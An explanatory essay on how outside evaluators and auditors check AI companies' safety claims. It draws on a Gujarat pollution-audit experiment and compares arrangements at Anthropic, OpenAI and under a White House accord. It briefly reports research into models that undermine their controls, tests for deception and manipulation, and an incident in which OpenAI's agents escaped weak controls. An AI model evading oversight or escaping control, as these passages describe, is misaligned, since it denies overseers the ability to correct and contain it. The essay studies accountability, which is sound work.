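- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
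- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have been more likely to attract the regulator's attention. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to file such a report, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the new system rather than from hiring more honest people.

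The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one, though other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the result may not carry over to other industries. Pollution is easier to audit than AI because a second team can repeat a reading at the same chimney a week later. Gujarat's regulator could also act on a bad report by closing the plant or cutting off its water and electricity.

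### Who checks AI companies, and on what terms

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to having a resident inspector. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six people on the team have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to a Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

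OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works on site within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The other two evaluators are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. All four can publish their findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what it could not examine.

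On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators for its pilot programme but argues that their access falls short of that pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that other safety researchers agree. OpenAI could still widen the access after the pilot.

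A third arrangement is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which since February has required outside review of the company's Risk Reports under some conditions. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, who must be free of major conflicts of interest, and shows them the report with few or no redactions. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require such a review, but it has had METR do some anyway. For one, METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

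The fourth arrangement covers the most companies. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

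On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards exist. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

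| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | Who can redact or delay | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Anthropic can redact narrow categories | METR can publish it but can't make Anthropic act |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay | The evaluator can publish it but can't make OpenAI act |
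| Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic | The report with few or no redactions | Anthropic can redact | The reviewer publishes its disagreement |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Whether the company's controls work | Depends on each auditor's contract | A board committee should see that the company fixes it |

In every case the company chooses its own checker, as the plants did under the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Payment varies. METR relies on donations and has in the past declined payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models and computing credit. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it also uses Accenture, which sells consulting services to large companies. Under the accord, each company hires its auditor, as the Gujarat plants did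 before the experiment.

Goodfire has an unusual conflict of interest because Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in it in 2025. Goodfire's praise for OpenAI would therefore be more convincing than praise from a company friendly to OpenAI, but OpenAI could dismiss Goodfire's criticism as a competitor's attack. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods.

None of the four arrangements includes anything like Gujarat's surprise second readings, but one could, because Anthropic and OpenAI each have more than one evaluator and METR works with both. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, so the first would know that its mistakes might be found.

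### What METR found at Anthropic

An outside review by METR has already exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read gave a best estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

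The public sentence may have been true, but it left out how close the figure was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it. Readers could not have discovered this on their own. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the speed of AI progress can trigger its remaining promises to delay, so the company had an incentive to keep the figure below two. That doesn't show it chose the wording for that reason. But the episode counts against the theory that companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products, because a company doing that would have rounded 1.97 up to two.

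METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A listener who trusts METR should therefore become more confident in Anthropic's safety claim, and less confident that Anthropic will promptly announce reaching a threshold.

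The terms of that review restricted Anthropic less than those for METR's embedded team, since Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Brinsa complains that the public got "the verdict without the evidence". Readers who don't know METR have to take its word instead of Anthropic's, which helps them only if they have more reason to trust METR than Anthropic.

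An earlier review suggests that outside reviewers can also improve what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) released two versions of its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. One assessed the original report, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

### Would anyone find out before release?

Suppose a company promises to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it, then skips the test. METR's team at Anthropic has the best chance of telling the public in time. It works beside the people who would have run the test, and a missing test is not customer data, legal advice or a detail of the model's design. But its six members may be looking at something else that month, and they would have to finish writing before the launch.

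Whether outsiders would notice a skipped test at OpenAI depends on the scope of each agreement. Apollo Research is looking for models that subvert their controls, and Transluce is reviewing alignment tests, so neither is checking for a missing cyber test. Transluce might well notice if OpenAI skipped a deception test during the six-week review. OpenAI could then ask for a delay in publication, possibly until after the launch.

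Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports come too late to influence most launches. METR published its November review almost four months after the date of the models it assessed. A late review could still show that Anthropic had broken a promise, which would affect how people judge its next promise.

An auditor under the accord could tell the board committee about the skipped test, and the directors could stop the release. That decision would prevent the harm, but the public might never hear of it. In that case, it would do little for the company's credibility, because the launch schedule would look the same to outsiders whether or not the auditor had found a problem.

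Some promises cover work done long before release, such as OpenAI's alleged assurance that it ran its tests under strict control. Before OpenAI's agents escaped, only someone with access at that stage could have seen that the controls were weak.

### What a checker cannot settle

Outsiders can confirm what a company did more easily than why it did it. When Amodei announced the delay in training in November, he said no safety or security incident had prompted it. METR's team at Anthropic, unlike any other outsider, could look for signs of such an incident, but it could not find out whether Amodei also expected the delay to please investors.

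Many safety claims are also too vague to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside evaluators to act less like auditors and more like scientists who produce new evidence. An auditor can confirm that a company published its risk report on time, but two honest evaluators could still disagree about whether the risk is really low, because that is a scientific question.

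Close access can make a checker dependent on a company even if the company doesn't pay it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

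The last point is the strongest. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. If Anthropic ends METR's access, METR can criticise it only from what it has already learned. An evaluator that reports too many broken promises risks losing access, just as a Gujarat auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing a client. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November, which is some evidence that it will accept that risk, but it has not yet had to report something that would stop a profitable launch.

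Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge whether an investigation was thorough, and a company would find it harder to get away with using a friendly evaluator. METR explained its methods in its report on the Hugging Face attack but did not include its code or the instructions it gave to AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

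Most people will never read such a report. Nearly three times as many Americans trust independent experts to make decisions about AI as trust AI companies, but the survey question was about experts in general. Someone who learns that METR's staff are friends with Anthropic's may decide that METR isn't independent. Others will hear only that "an outside auditor" approved a model, and won't know whether the auditor was METR or a firm the company hired because it was easy to please.

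A check can change a company's conduct even if the public has never heard of the checker. As far as Duflo and colleagues could tell, the plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they understood that the regulator would now get accurate reports, not because local people had started to trust the auditors.
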